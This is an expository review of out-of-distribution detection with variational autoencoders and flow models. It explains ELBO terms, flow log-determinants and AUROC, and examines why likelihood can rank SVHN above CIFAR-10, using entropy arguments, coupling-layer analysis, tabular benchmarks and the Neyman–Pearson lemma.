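# Whether likelihood is the most informative statistic for out-of-distribution detection in VAEs and flow models

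## The detection task, the two kinds of model and their likelihoods

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine learning system comes from the distribution that produced the system's training data. Inputs that do are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. A common approach is to train a generative model, which learns the training distribution, and use it to compute a statistic for each new input. The usual statistic is the likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to the input. Likelihood has proved unreliable for OOD detection, so researchers have looked for a better statistic among the parts that make up the likelihood, which the model supplies separately, and elsewhere in the model.

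Detection matters because models can fail badly, and with high confidence, on data unlike their training data. In clinical recordings of brain activity, for example, a new recording device or a different patient population can shift the data. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, explain that a detector would let the system abstain or hand the case to a human expert.

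### Training on one distribution, scoring single inputs

The developer has only a training set of ID data, without class labels, examples of OOD data or an estimate of how common OOD inputs will be. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) treats each new input as a draw from a mixture $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)\tilde p$, where $p$ is the training distribution, and the proportion $\alpha$ and the other distribution $\tilde p$ are unknown. Inputs arrive one at a time. For each, the detector computes a statistic, a number or short list of numbers that depends on the input and the trained model, and turns it into a score. *Interpreting Rate-Distortion of Variational Autoencoder and Using Model Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection* (Park, Adosoglou and Pardalos, 2020) counts an input as anomalous when its score reaches a threshold $\gamma$.

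ID data are enough to set that threshold for a chosen rate of false alarms. A developer who accepts false alarms on 5% of ID inputs sets the threshold at the score that 5% of held-out ID inputs exceed. Balancing false alarms against missed OOD inputs is harder because it requires both ID and OOD examples, as Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) point out in *The Signal in the Noise*.

Several fields work on nearly the same problem, and Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that people use their names interchangeably. Anomaly detection tolerates a few abnormal examples in the training set, whereas novelty detection assumes there are none. Open-set recognition starts from labelled classes and must classify familiar inputs as well as detect unfamiliar ones. Much OOD work also starts from a classifier trained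 on labelled data and computes the score from its outputs, but such scores may track the classifier's errors rather than shifts in the data. On brain recordings, Bomatter and Gouk found that classifier-based scores mostly failed to detect shifted data but did predict the classifier's errors. Scores from a generative model detected the shifts considerably better.

### The variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) describes each input $x$ through a latent code $z$, usually much shorter than the input. The model has a prior $p(z)$ over codes, typically a standard Gaussian. A neural network called the decoder turns a code into a distribution over inputs, $p(x|z)$. A second network, the encoder, turns an input into a distribution $q(z|x)$ over the codes that might have produced it. The likelihood of $x$ is an average over all codes, $p(x)=\int p(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz$, and with a neural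 decoder this integral is too hard to compute exactly. Training therefore raises a lower bound on the likelihood instead.

Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, give the derivation in one line. Rewrite the integral as an average over codes drawn from the encoder, then move the logarithm inside the average. The logarithm is concave, so this step can only lower the value (Jensen's inequality):

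$$\log p(x)=\log \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\frac{p(x|z)\,p(z)}{q(z|x)}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log\frac{p(x|z)\,p(z)}{q(z|x)}\right]$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Splitting its logarithm gives two terms:

$$\text{ELBO}(x)=-\Big(\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)}_{\text{rate}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[-\log p(x|z)\big]}_{\text{distortion}}\Big)$$

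KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The names "rate" and "distortion" come from data compression. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) explains that the rate is the number of extra bits needed to transmit a code from the encoder using a coding scheme designed for the prior. The distortion is the penalty for whatever the code leaves out. The paper defines both as averages over a dataset, while OOD detection uses the values for one input.

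For a Gaussian encoder with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ in each latent dimension, Park and colleagues write the rate out in full:

$$\text{rate}(x)=\sum_j\left(\log\frac{1}{\sigma_j}+\frac{\sigma_j^2+\mu_j^2}{2}-\frac12\right)$$

An input can have a high rate because its code lies far from the origin or because the encoder's distribution for it is very narrow. With a single latent dimension, the rate is 2 nats (the unit of information under natural logarithms) for $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=1$, and about 1.8 nats for $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=0.1$. The entropy of the encoder's distribution, called the posterior entropy, distinguishes the two cases. It is 1.42 nats in the first and −0.88 nats in the second.

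Adding rate and distortion loses information in the same way. An image with a rate of 20 and a distortion of 80 has the same ELBO, −100, as one with a rate of 60 and a distortion of 40. Alemi and colleagues demonstrated the corresponding effect for whole models. On a toy dataset, a VAE trained in the ordinary way and one trained towards a rate of 0.5 nats both reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly, but the ordinary VAE ended with a rate of 0.0002 nats, so its latent code carried almost no information about the input. An input's rate therefore depends heavily on the VAE's design and training, even where the likelihood does not.

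The ELBO is lower than the true log-likelihood by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x))$, the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior, which is the distribution of codes that the prior and decoder imply for the input $x$. This gap varies between inputs, and training does nothing to keep it small on OOD data, so the ELBO and the likelihood can rank inputs differently.

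Burda and colleagues narrow the gap by drawing $k$ codes from the encoder and averaging before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_k(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_k\sim q(z|x)}\left[\log\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{p(x,z_i)}{q(z_i|x)}\right]$$

With $k=1$ this is the ELBO. They prove that the bound never loosens as $k$ grows, and that it approaches $\log p(x)$ if the ratio inside the sum is bounded. To see why averaging helps, suppose the ratio is 1 for half of the encoder's codes and 9 for the other half. The true likelihood is their mean, 5, whose logarithm is 1.61. The ELBO averages the logarithms 0 and 2.20 to get 1.10, while $\mathcal{L}_2$ is 1.35. In OOD papers, a VAE's likelihood is often an estimate of this sort. Morningstar and colleagues, for example, use 16 samples.

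### The flow model

A flow model, or normalizing flow, transforms data into latent vectors of the same dimension by an invertible function. Each input $x$ has exactly one latent vector $z$, so the average over codes disappears. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, state the resulting change-of-variables formula as

$$\log p(x)=\log p(z)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|$$

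The latent density term, $\log p(z)$, is the log-density of $z$ under a simple base distribution. For a standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions it equals $-\|z\|^2/2-(D/2)\log 2\pi$, which depends only on how far $z$ lies from the origin. The log-determinant term accounts for changes in volume. The Jacobian, $\partial z/\partial x$, is the matrix of the transformation's partial derivatives, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the transformation scales the volume of a small region around $x$. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* that a small region carries the same probability mass before and after the transformation, so its density must change when its volume does. If the region around $x$ expands on its way to the latent space, the density at $x$ is higher than the density at $z$.

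Here too, different combinations of terms can give the same log-likelihood. In a one-dimensional flow, an input at $z=0$ where the transformation leaves volume unchanged has a log-likelihood of −0.92. An input at $z=2$ has a latent log-density of −2.92, but its log-likelihood is also −0.92 if the transformation stretches space there by a factor of 7.4.

Computing a general determinant takes time proportional to $D^3$, and a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has $D=3{,}072$. Glow, the flow that Kingma and Dhariwal published in 2018 and that many OOD experiments use, restricts the transformation so that the determinant becomes cheap. Continuous flows take another route. They move a point from the latent space to the data space along a path that follows a differential equation, $dz/dt=f(z(t),t)$, and Grathwohl, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *FFJORD*, compute the likelihood as

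$$\log p(x)=\log p(z(t_0))-\int_{t_0}^{t_1}\mathrm{Tr}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z(t)}\right)dt$$

where $z(t_0)$ is the latent vector and $z(t_1)=x$. The trace is the divergence of $f$, the speed at which neighbouring points spread apart, and minus its integral takes the place of the log-determinant. Grathwohl and colleagues estimate the trace by multiplying the Jacobian on both sides by a random vector, at a cost that grows only linearly with $D$.

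Grathwohl and colleagues also note that a flow gives its exact log-likelihood, or for large continuous flows an unbiased estimate of it, while a VAE can efficiently give only a lower bound. This difference affects any comparison between the two kinds of model. But even a flow's exact density can be a poor estimate of the density that generated the data.

### AUROC

The standard measure of a detector is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed for medical imaging that this area is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. They compute it by comparing every diseased case with every healthy case, scoring 1 for a correct ranking, ½ for a tie and 0 for a wrong ranking, and averaging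 the scores. In OOD detection, the OOD inputs take the place of the diseased patients.

Suppose the score is the negative log-likelihood, so that less likely inputs score higher and look more suspicious. Four ID inputs score 4, 6, 7 and 9, and three OOD inputs score 2, 3 and 5. The OOD input looks more suspicious in only one of the twelve pairs (5 against 4), so the AUROC is 1/12, or about 0.08. Guessing would give 0.5. The score separates the groups well but in the wrong direction, and flipping its sign would raise the AUROC to 0.92. An AUROC of 0.06 likewise means that the OOD input looks less suspicious than the ID input in 94% of pairs. However, a developer without OOD data cannot know that the sign needs flipping.

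### The image datasets

Most experiments train a model on one public image dataset and test whether a detector flags images from another. "CIFAR-10 to SVHN" means that the training data are CIFAR-10 and the OOD data are SVHN.

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| MNIST | greyscale handwritten digits |
| FashionMNIST | greyscale pictures of clothing |
| Omniglot | handwritten characters from many alphabets |
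| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 small colour photographs in 10 object categories |
| CIFAR-100 | similar photographs in 100 categories, none shared with CIFAR-10 |
| SVHN | house numbers from Google Street View, about 99,000 in the standard training and test sets |
| CelebA | over 200,000 photographs of celebrities |
| ImageNet32 | photographs from the ImageNet collection, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels |

Some dataset pairs are much harder to separate than others. Morningstar and colleagues used the likelihood from a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 0.064 against SVHN and 0.520 against CIFAR-100. Reversing the score would give 0.936 on SVHN but only 0.480 on CIFAR-100, where likelihood carries almost no signal in either direction.

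Image preparation can matter more than the choice of statistic. Bomatter and colleagues cite an experiment by Heng and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, in which the detector reached an AUROC of 0.999 when the lower-resolution images were enlarged, which made them blurry, but only 0.502 when the higher-resolution images were shrunk instead. Results from two papers on the same pair of datasets may therefore not be comparable.

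### What "most informative" can mean

Whether a statistic is informative depends on what the detector may do with it.

A one-sided rule flags an input when its statistic passes a threshold in a direction fixed beforehand. Kim and Yoon use such a rule, counting an input as OOD when its likelihood falls below a threshold. Under a one-sided rule, the best statistic is the one with the highest AUROC in the expected direction, and a statistic with an AUROC of 0.06 does worse than random guessing.

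A typicality rule flags an input when its statistic is unusually high or low compared with ID values. Bomatter and Gouk describe a version for likelihood, which scores an input by the absolute difference between its negative log-likelihood and the average over ID data. Suppose a statistic has values 4, 5 and 6 for ID inputs and 1, 2, 8 and 9 for OOD inputs. A one-sided rule gets an AUROC of 0.5, while a typicality rule gets 1. An AUROC near 0.5 therefore shows only that a one-sided cut fails, and the statistic may still separate ID from OOD inputs.

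Distance from the average is a crude measure of how unusual an input is, and it does not extend naturally to several statistics at once. A second-stage density addresses both problems. The developer computes the statistics on ID data and fits a simple model to them, such as a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump at each observed value and adds the bumps up. A new input is suspicious if its statistics fall where this density is low. The developer can instead use a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the ID values. Morningstar and colleagues' detector, DoSE, uses this second-stage approach.

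The most generous standard assumes that the OOD distribution is known. The developer can then choose whatever cut best separates the two groups, including a reversed one, and the best statistic is the one whose ID and OOD values overlap least. Developers don't know the OOD distribution when they deploy a detector, but this standard measures how well a statistic can separate the groups, whether or not anyone could have known in advance how to use it.

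These standards give very different results for the same likelihoods. For Glow's likelihood on CIFAR-10 to SVHN, the one-sided rule gives the 0.064 above and a typicality rule gives 0.870. Someone who knew the OOD distribution could get at least 0.936 by reversing the sign. The typicality rule does a little worse than the reversed score because it also treats ID images with unusually low likelihood as suspect.

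Morningstar and colleagues objected that earlier work had "taken for granted" that the likelihood should be the most informative statistic, whether it was thresholded directly or used to measure typicality. The assumption is natural because training usually maximises the likelihood. They suggested that for both VAEs and flows "its constituents or an alternative" might be more informative. If each input's latent log-density under a flow is plotted against its log-determinant, inputs of equal likelihood lie on a line of slope −1. A rule that uses only the sum of the two terms cannot distinguish OOD inputs from ID inputs on the same line. When the OOD distribution is known, the best detector using both terms does at least as well as the best one using only their sum, because the sum can be computed from the terms. However, either term alone may do worse than the sum, and a detector fitted only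 to ID data may be unable to use the extra information.

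## How well the likelihood works alone, and what it measures

The idea of flagging inputs with a low likelihood goes back to *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994), which applied it to monitoring oil flow in pipelines that carry a mixture of fluids. According to Morningstar and colleagues, Bishop trained a model on four classes of data, with 16 features per input, and a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood detected inputs from a fifth class. They add that this success may have been a coincidence or may have depended on the small number of features.

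Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, set out Bishop's reasoning. Deciding whether an input is OOD means choosing between two distributions, $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$. For a given rate of false alarms, a threshold on the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ misses the fewest OOD inputs. The developer does not know $p_{\text{out}}$, so Bishop suggested treating it as a constant, reasoning that OOD inputs could appear anywhere in a large region. The ratio is then highest where $p_{\text{in}}$ is lowest, so flagging low-likelihood inputs is the best possible rule when OOD inputs are spread evenly over the input space. Real OOD inputs rarely are. Nearly all possible images look like random noise, and photographs of house numbers, for example, occupy a tiny part of the space.

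### Reversed likelihoods on images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the rule on modern image models. They reported likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN. Over 3,072 pixel values, that difference makes the average log-likelihood about 2,300 nats higher for SVHN images. A Glow trained on FashionMNIST averaged 2.958 bits on its own test images and 1.833 on MNIST. Histograms showed that the whole distribution of OOD likelihoods had shifted upwards, so the higher averages were not due to a few extreme images.

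They found the same reversal when a model was trained on CelebA and tested on SVHN. A Glow trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet, though the difference was modest for the two CIFAR datasets. The reversal also occurred in two models that are not flows, a VAE and a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. Both showed it when trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, and when trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST.

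Swapping the two datasets removes the reversal. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods, as expected, and that MNIST to FashionMNIST works too. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, measured the AUROC of Glow's likelihood in both directions for five pairs of datasets:

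| Datasets | AUROC, trained on the first | AUROC, trained on the second |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.072 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 0.085 | 0.990 |
| CelebA and SVHN | 0.154 | 0.985 |
| CelebA and CIFAR-10 | 0.748 | 0.509 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 0.486 | 0.526 |

In the first three rows, the likelihood separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution data well whichever dataset the model is trained on, but the direction changes. A developer who learned to flag high likelihoods from a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN would get almost everything wrong when the datasets were swapped. Even for one model, no single direction works for every test dataset. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 ranks SVHN far above CIFAR-10, but its likelihoods don't separate CelebA from CIFAR-10 in either direction.

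Nalisnick and colleagues looked for simple fixes. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows barely changed the result. Stopping the training early would not have helped, because SVHN had a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 throughout. The same was true under a version of Glow whose log-determinant is the same for every input. The likelihoods of artificial images were more informative. A uniformly grey image scored 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, a higher likelihood than any real dataset, while images of random pixels scored 15.773.

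Their explanation starts from a second-order approximation. Suppose that the ID distribution $P$ and the OOD distribution $Q$ have the same mean $x_0$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$. Expanding the model's log-density $\log p_\theta$ around $x_0$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log p_\theta(x)]\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p_\theta(x_0)\,(\Sigma_Q-\Sigma_P)\big\}$$

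If the log-density curves downwards away from $x_0$, the dataset that stays closer to $x_0$ gets the higher average likelihood. SVHN has nearly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance in all three colour channels. For a Glow model with a constant log-determinant, the approximation therefore gives SVHN the higher likelihood for any parameter values. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. As a check, they moved pixel values towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, and the likelihood of both datasets rose. They call the approximation crude. The result for any parameter values also does not cover ordinary Glow, whose log-determinant varies.

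### The KL divergence and the entropy

An exact account needs no assumption about means or about the type of model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, use a standard identity. Write $p$ for the true density of $P$ and $P_\theta$ for the model's distribution, and divide and multiply by $p$ inside the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log p_\theta(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log p(x)]=-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)-H(P)$$

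$H(P)$ is the entropy of $P$, which is high when the distribution is spread out and low when it is concentrated. The same steps for $Q$ give $-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)-H(Q)$. Subtracting the second result from the first gives the average advantage of ID inputs over OOD inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log p_\theta(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(x)]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)+H(Q)-H(P)$$

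A rule that flags low likelihoods works only if this gap is positive. The first term always helps, and it grows as the OOD distribution moves away from the model. The second is the model's error on its own training distribution, which is zero for a perfect model. The entropies do not depend on the model, so training cannot change them. If the OOD data are much less varied than the ID data, $H(Q)-H(P)$ is a large negative number that can outweigh the other terms, even when the model is perfect.

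Take $P=\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ and $Q=\mathcal{N}(0,0.25\,I)$ in 100 dimensions, with a perfect model of $P$. The OOD inputs have the same mean as the ID inputs and half the standard deviation. The terms are

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\tfrac{100}{2}\,(0.25-1-\ln 0.25)=31.8,\qquad H(Q)-H(P)=\tfrac{100}{2}\ln 0.25=-69.3$$

so the gap is −37.5 nats, and OOD inputs score higher by that amount on average. Nearly all ID samples lie about 10 units from the origin and nearly all OOD samples about 5 units from it, where the density is higher.

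The average likelihoods can differ even if the two distributions overlap a lot, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the overlap. If the mean log-likelihood is $\mu$ higher for OOD inputs than for ID inputs, and the variances of the two sets of log-likelihoods sum to $\sigma^2$, an OOD input has a higher likelihood than an ID input in at least a fraction $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$ of pairs. Here the variances are 50 and 3.1, so the bound is 96%. The actual fraction is much closer to 1, so the one-sided rule has an AUROC of practically zero. The likelihood still separates the two groups almost perfectly. The ID log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of about 7 nats, so OOD inputs are more than five standard deviations above the ID average, and a typicality rule would detect nearly all of them.

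In this example, one-sided detection gets worse as the number of dimensions grows, because each dimension contributes −0.375 nats to the gap while the spread of the log-likelihoods grows only with the square root of the number of dimensions. The one-sided AUROC is 0.30 with one dimension and 0.02 with ten. Zhang and Wischik work through the one-dimensional case and argue against calling the outcome a paradox. In their view, low density is a sound reason to call an input an outlier, but OOD detection means deciding whether an input came from another distribution, which may consist largely of inputs that are not outliers.

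Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the KL term or the entropy difference on real images, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions, but Nalisnick and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. A Glow trained on SVHN averages 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images. Treating that as the entropy of SVHN, and 3.464 bits per dimension as the entropy of CIFAR-10, gives a KL term of +0.332 and an entropy difference of −1.407, for a total of −1.075 bits per dimension. Both entropies are probably overestimates, since neither model is perfect. On these figures, the entropy difference is about four times as large as the KL term that should make SVHN images detectable.

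Entropy cannot be the whole explanation. If CIFAR-10 and SVHN images never overlap, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give every SVHN image a density of zero. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$ would then be infinite, and detection would be trivial. Trained models do not behave this way, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the problem. The identity also assumes that the data have a density over the whole input space, which may be false if images lie on a surface of much lower dimension.

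### What flows learn from images

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside trained flows to see where the likelihood comes from. Glow and its predecessor RealNVP consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of the image, $x_{\text{id}}$, unchanged and transforms the rest, $x_{\text{change}}$:

$$y_{\text{change}}=\big(x_{\text{change}}+t(x_{\text{id}})\big)\odot\exp\big(s(x_{\text{id}})\big)$$

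A neural network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$ from the unchanged part, and $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication. The layer adds the sum of the values in $s$ to the log-determinant, so large scales raise the likelihood. But large scales also magnify whatever remains after the shift, which moves the latent vector away from the origin and lowers the latent density. The layer can have large scales without lowering the latent density much only if $-t$ is close to $x_{\text{change}}$. So an image gets a high likelihood when the network can predict the pixels in $x_{\text{change}}$ from the unchanged ones.

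That is easy to do without knowing what the image shows. Many coupling layers hide pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, usually of similar colour. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP on FashionMNIST and found that it predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits as easily as those of clothing images. The scales were largest in plain backgrounds and in big patches of one colour, where prediction is easiest.

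They then replaced the checkerboard with masks that hide the top or bottom half of the image, which should make prediction from neighbours much harder. The first layer predicted the hidden half poorly, but the later layers reconstructed their hidden halves almost perfectly, even for MNIST digits, which the flow was not trained on. A network trained only on clothes cannot infer the top half of a digit from its bottom half. The first layer must therefore have encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it. Like copying colours from neighbouring pixels, this mechanism is not specific to clothes.

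Flows can do better. When Kirichenko and colleagues explicitly trained a flow to tell two datasets apart, it gave one a high likelihood and the other a low one. Ordinary training doesn't push a flow to do this. A flow that generalises must put some probability outside its training images, but moving that probability from one kind of unseen image to another doesn't change the training likelihood, so the architecture determines which unseen images get it. Consistent with this, making the networks inside the coupling layers less powerful improved the detection of MNIST images by a flow trained on FashionMNIST.

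These results help explain why the KL term is so small. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needs only 16% more bits for SVHN than a Glow trained on SVHN, because much of what the CIFAR-10 model learned about neighbouring pixels applies to any photograph. The likelihood mostly measures how predictable an image's pixels are, and house numbers on plain backgrounds are very predictable.

An experiment by Kim and Yoon shows how much depends on fine detail. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, then added Gaussian noise to the SVHN images and left the ID images alone. As they raised the noise's standard deviation from 0.001 to 0.02, the AUROC climbed from a very low value and came close to 1 once the noise passed about 0.01. They explain the change through entropy. For noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions, the average advantage of ID inputs is at least

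$$\frac d2\log\left(e^{2H(Q)/d}+2\pi e\sigma^2\right)-H(P)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

and the first term, a lower bound on the entropy of the noisy OOD data, grows with $\sigma$. Kirichenko and colleagues' account fits equally well, since no network can predict independent noise from neighbouring pixels.

As the AUROC rises, it must pass through 0.5. At that noise level, Glow's likelihood separates house numbers from photographs of animals and vehicles no better than guessing, although the digits are as unlike the photographs as before. The experiment is useful for diagnosis but could not be used as a detector, because Kim and Yoon had to know which images were OOD to add noise only to those. SPEM, the detector they built from it, instead sets the noise by how similar an image is to the training images.

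### Where a low likelihood does identify OOD inputs

On images, the one-sided rule works when the OOD data are more varied than the ID data, as in SVHN to CIFAR-10, because the entropy difference then adds to the KL term. It can also work when the OOD images are far enough from anything the model has learned. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) used it in *FlowGuard* to detect model-stealing attacks, in which an attacker sends a classifier artificial queries and trains a copy on its answers. They fitted a continuous flow to CIFAR-10 and compared 200 queries from each of two attacks with 200 real images. The AUROC was 0.92 for one attack and 1.00 for the other, but the detector also flagged 17% of the real images at the chosen threshold, and each condition was run only once. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute the low scores to the queries being on a lower-dimensional surface than real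 data. That alone would tend to reduce the queries' entropy and raise their likelihood, so if they are right, the KL term must be large enough to outweigh this effect.

The strongest evidence in favour of the likelihood comes from tabular data. Kim and colleagues tested it against 13 other detectors on all 47 tables in ADBench, a public benchmark for anomaly detection. They trained on half of each table's normal rows and tested on the other half and all the anomalies. The flow's likelihood had the highest mean AUROC (0.858, against 0.836 for the next best method) and the best average rank (3.74 out of 14). They gave every method the same advantage by choosing its settings to maximise its mean AUROC across the tables, which a developer could not do without labelled anomalies.

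Reversal, meaning an AUROC below 0.5, occurred on only one table, a yeast dataset where the likelihood scored 0.465. Eight of the 13 rivals also scored below 0.5 there, and the best reached only 0.632. Kim and colleagues also propose a definition under which a reversal counts as counterintuitive only if most rival detectors do better by a clear margin. No table met it, but this result is less persuasive than the plain AUROC figures. The main tests set the margin at 0.3 or more, and no rival beat the likelihood by more than 0.17 on any table, so no table could have met the definition at those settings. Lowering the margin to 0.002 still produced no case, but the definition uses the smallest lead among the better detectors, so one rival that is barely ahead can prevent a positive finding.

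In the study by Kim and colleagues, a simple low-likelihood threshold beat a typicality test on every aggregate measure, although the typicality test was far better on CIFAR-10 to SVHN. They used NICE, an early flow that changes volume by the same factor everywhere, so its likelihood ranks inputs by latent density alone. RealNVP, whose log-determinant varies between inputs, did worse on all the aggregate measures.

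One reason Kim and colleagues give for the difference between tables and images is that most ADBench tables have fewer than 100 features, so an unfavourable entropy difference accumulates over fewer dimensions, as in the Gaussian example. They tested this by reducing images to a limited number of statistically independent components and training RealNVP on those. When the model was trained on CelebA and tested against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.121 with 1,024 components to 0.471 with 30. But when it was trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-100, where the likelihood already worked, the AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.862. Lowering the dimension moved the AUROC towards 0.5, the chance level, in both cases. This can explain why tables seldom show a strong reversal, but not why the likelihood detects anomalies in them so well. High dimension also does not always harm detection, since the AUROC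 was 0.875 on the widest table, which has 1,555 features describing internet advertisements.

Their other reason is that the features of a table are less correlated than neighbouring pixels. They estimated each dataset's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary, and divided it by the number of features. The ratio was at most 2% for the four image datasets (about 11 dimensions out of 3,072 for CIFAR-10) and between 39% and 81% for four example tables. When features are less correlated, a flow has fewer generic regularities to learn, and it is these regularities that would apply equally well to anomalies. Kim and colleagues leave out raw genomic data, which can have tens of thousands of highly correlated features and may therefore behave more like images.

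The type of anomaly may also matter. If most anomalies in such tables are unusual rows scattered around the normal ones, they are outliers in Zhang and Wischik's sense, and Bishop's assumption of a constant $p_{\text{out}}$ suits them. Kim and colleagues did not measure the entropy of the anomalies, so this is a conjecture.

Changing how images are represented can make them more like tabular data. Kirichenko and colleagues found that detection improves when a flow is trained on high-level features extracted from images instead of on pixels. Kim and colleagues tested the likelihood on ten ADBench datasets made of image or text features from pretrained networks, and it beat six other deep detectors on nine of them. Its AUROC was 0.953 on features from CIFAR-10 but only 0.584 on features from SVHN and 0.501 on film reviews, where the best other detector scored 0.540. Good features can prevent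 a reversal but still contain little information that the likelihood or the other detectors can use.

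## Whether theory allows one best statistic

Bishop's argument started from the 1933 Neyman–Pearson lemma. By this lemma, if a developer knows both the ID density $p$ and the OOD density $q$, flagging inputs with a low ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ catches the most OOD inputs for a given rate of false alarms.

The proof is short. Let $R$ be the set of inputs that the ratio rule flags, so that $q(x)>c\,p(x)$ inside $R$ and $q(x)\le c\,p(x)$ outside it, for some constant $c$. Let $R'$ be the set that a rival rule flags, with no more false alarms. The rules disagree only on inputs that belong to one set and not the other, and for those

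$$Q(R\setminus R')\;\ge\;c\,P(R\setminus R')\;\ge\;c\,P(R'\setminus R)\;\ge\;Q(R'\setminus R)$$

The outer steps use the definition of $R$, and the middle step uses the rival rule's false-alarm rate. So OOD inputs that only the ratio rule flags are at least as common as those that only the rival rule flags. This holds at every false-alarm rate, so the ratio also has the highest possible AUROC.

The likelihood ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio $p/q$ if $q$ is uniform, as Bishop assumed. The orders can also happen to match for other choices of $q$. For example, if the ID data follow $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ and the OOD data follow a wider Gaussian with the same centre, both $p$ and $p/q$ fall with distance from the centre. If the OOD Gaussian is narrower, $p/q$ rises with distance, so the best rule flags inputs with high likelihood as OOD.

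*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-dimensional example with ID data from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and OOD data from $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$. The ratio $p/q$ falls steadily as $x$ rises, so the best statistic is $x$ itself, with an AUROC of 0.921. The true likelihood depends only on the distance from zero and has an AUROC of 0.855. If the OOD data come from $\mathcal{N}(-2,1)$ instead, the likelihood still has an AUROC of 0.855, but flagging high values of $x$ gives only 0.079. The likelihood therefore performs reasonably well in both cases, but a different statistic is better in each.

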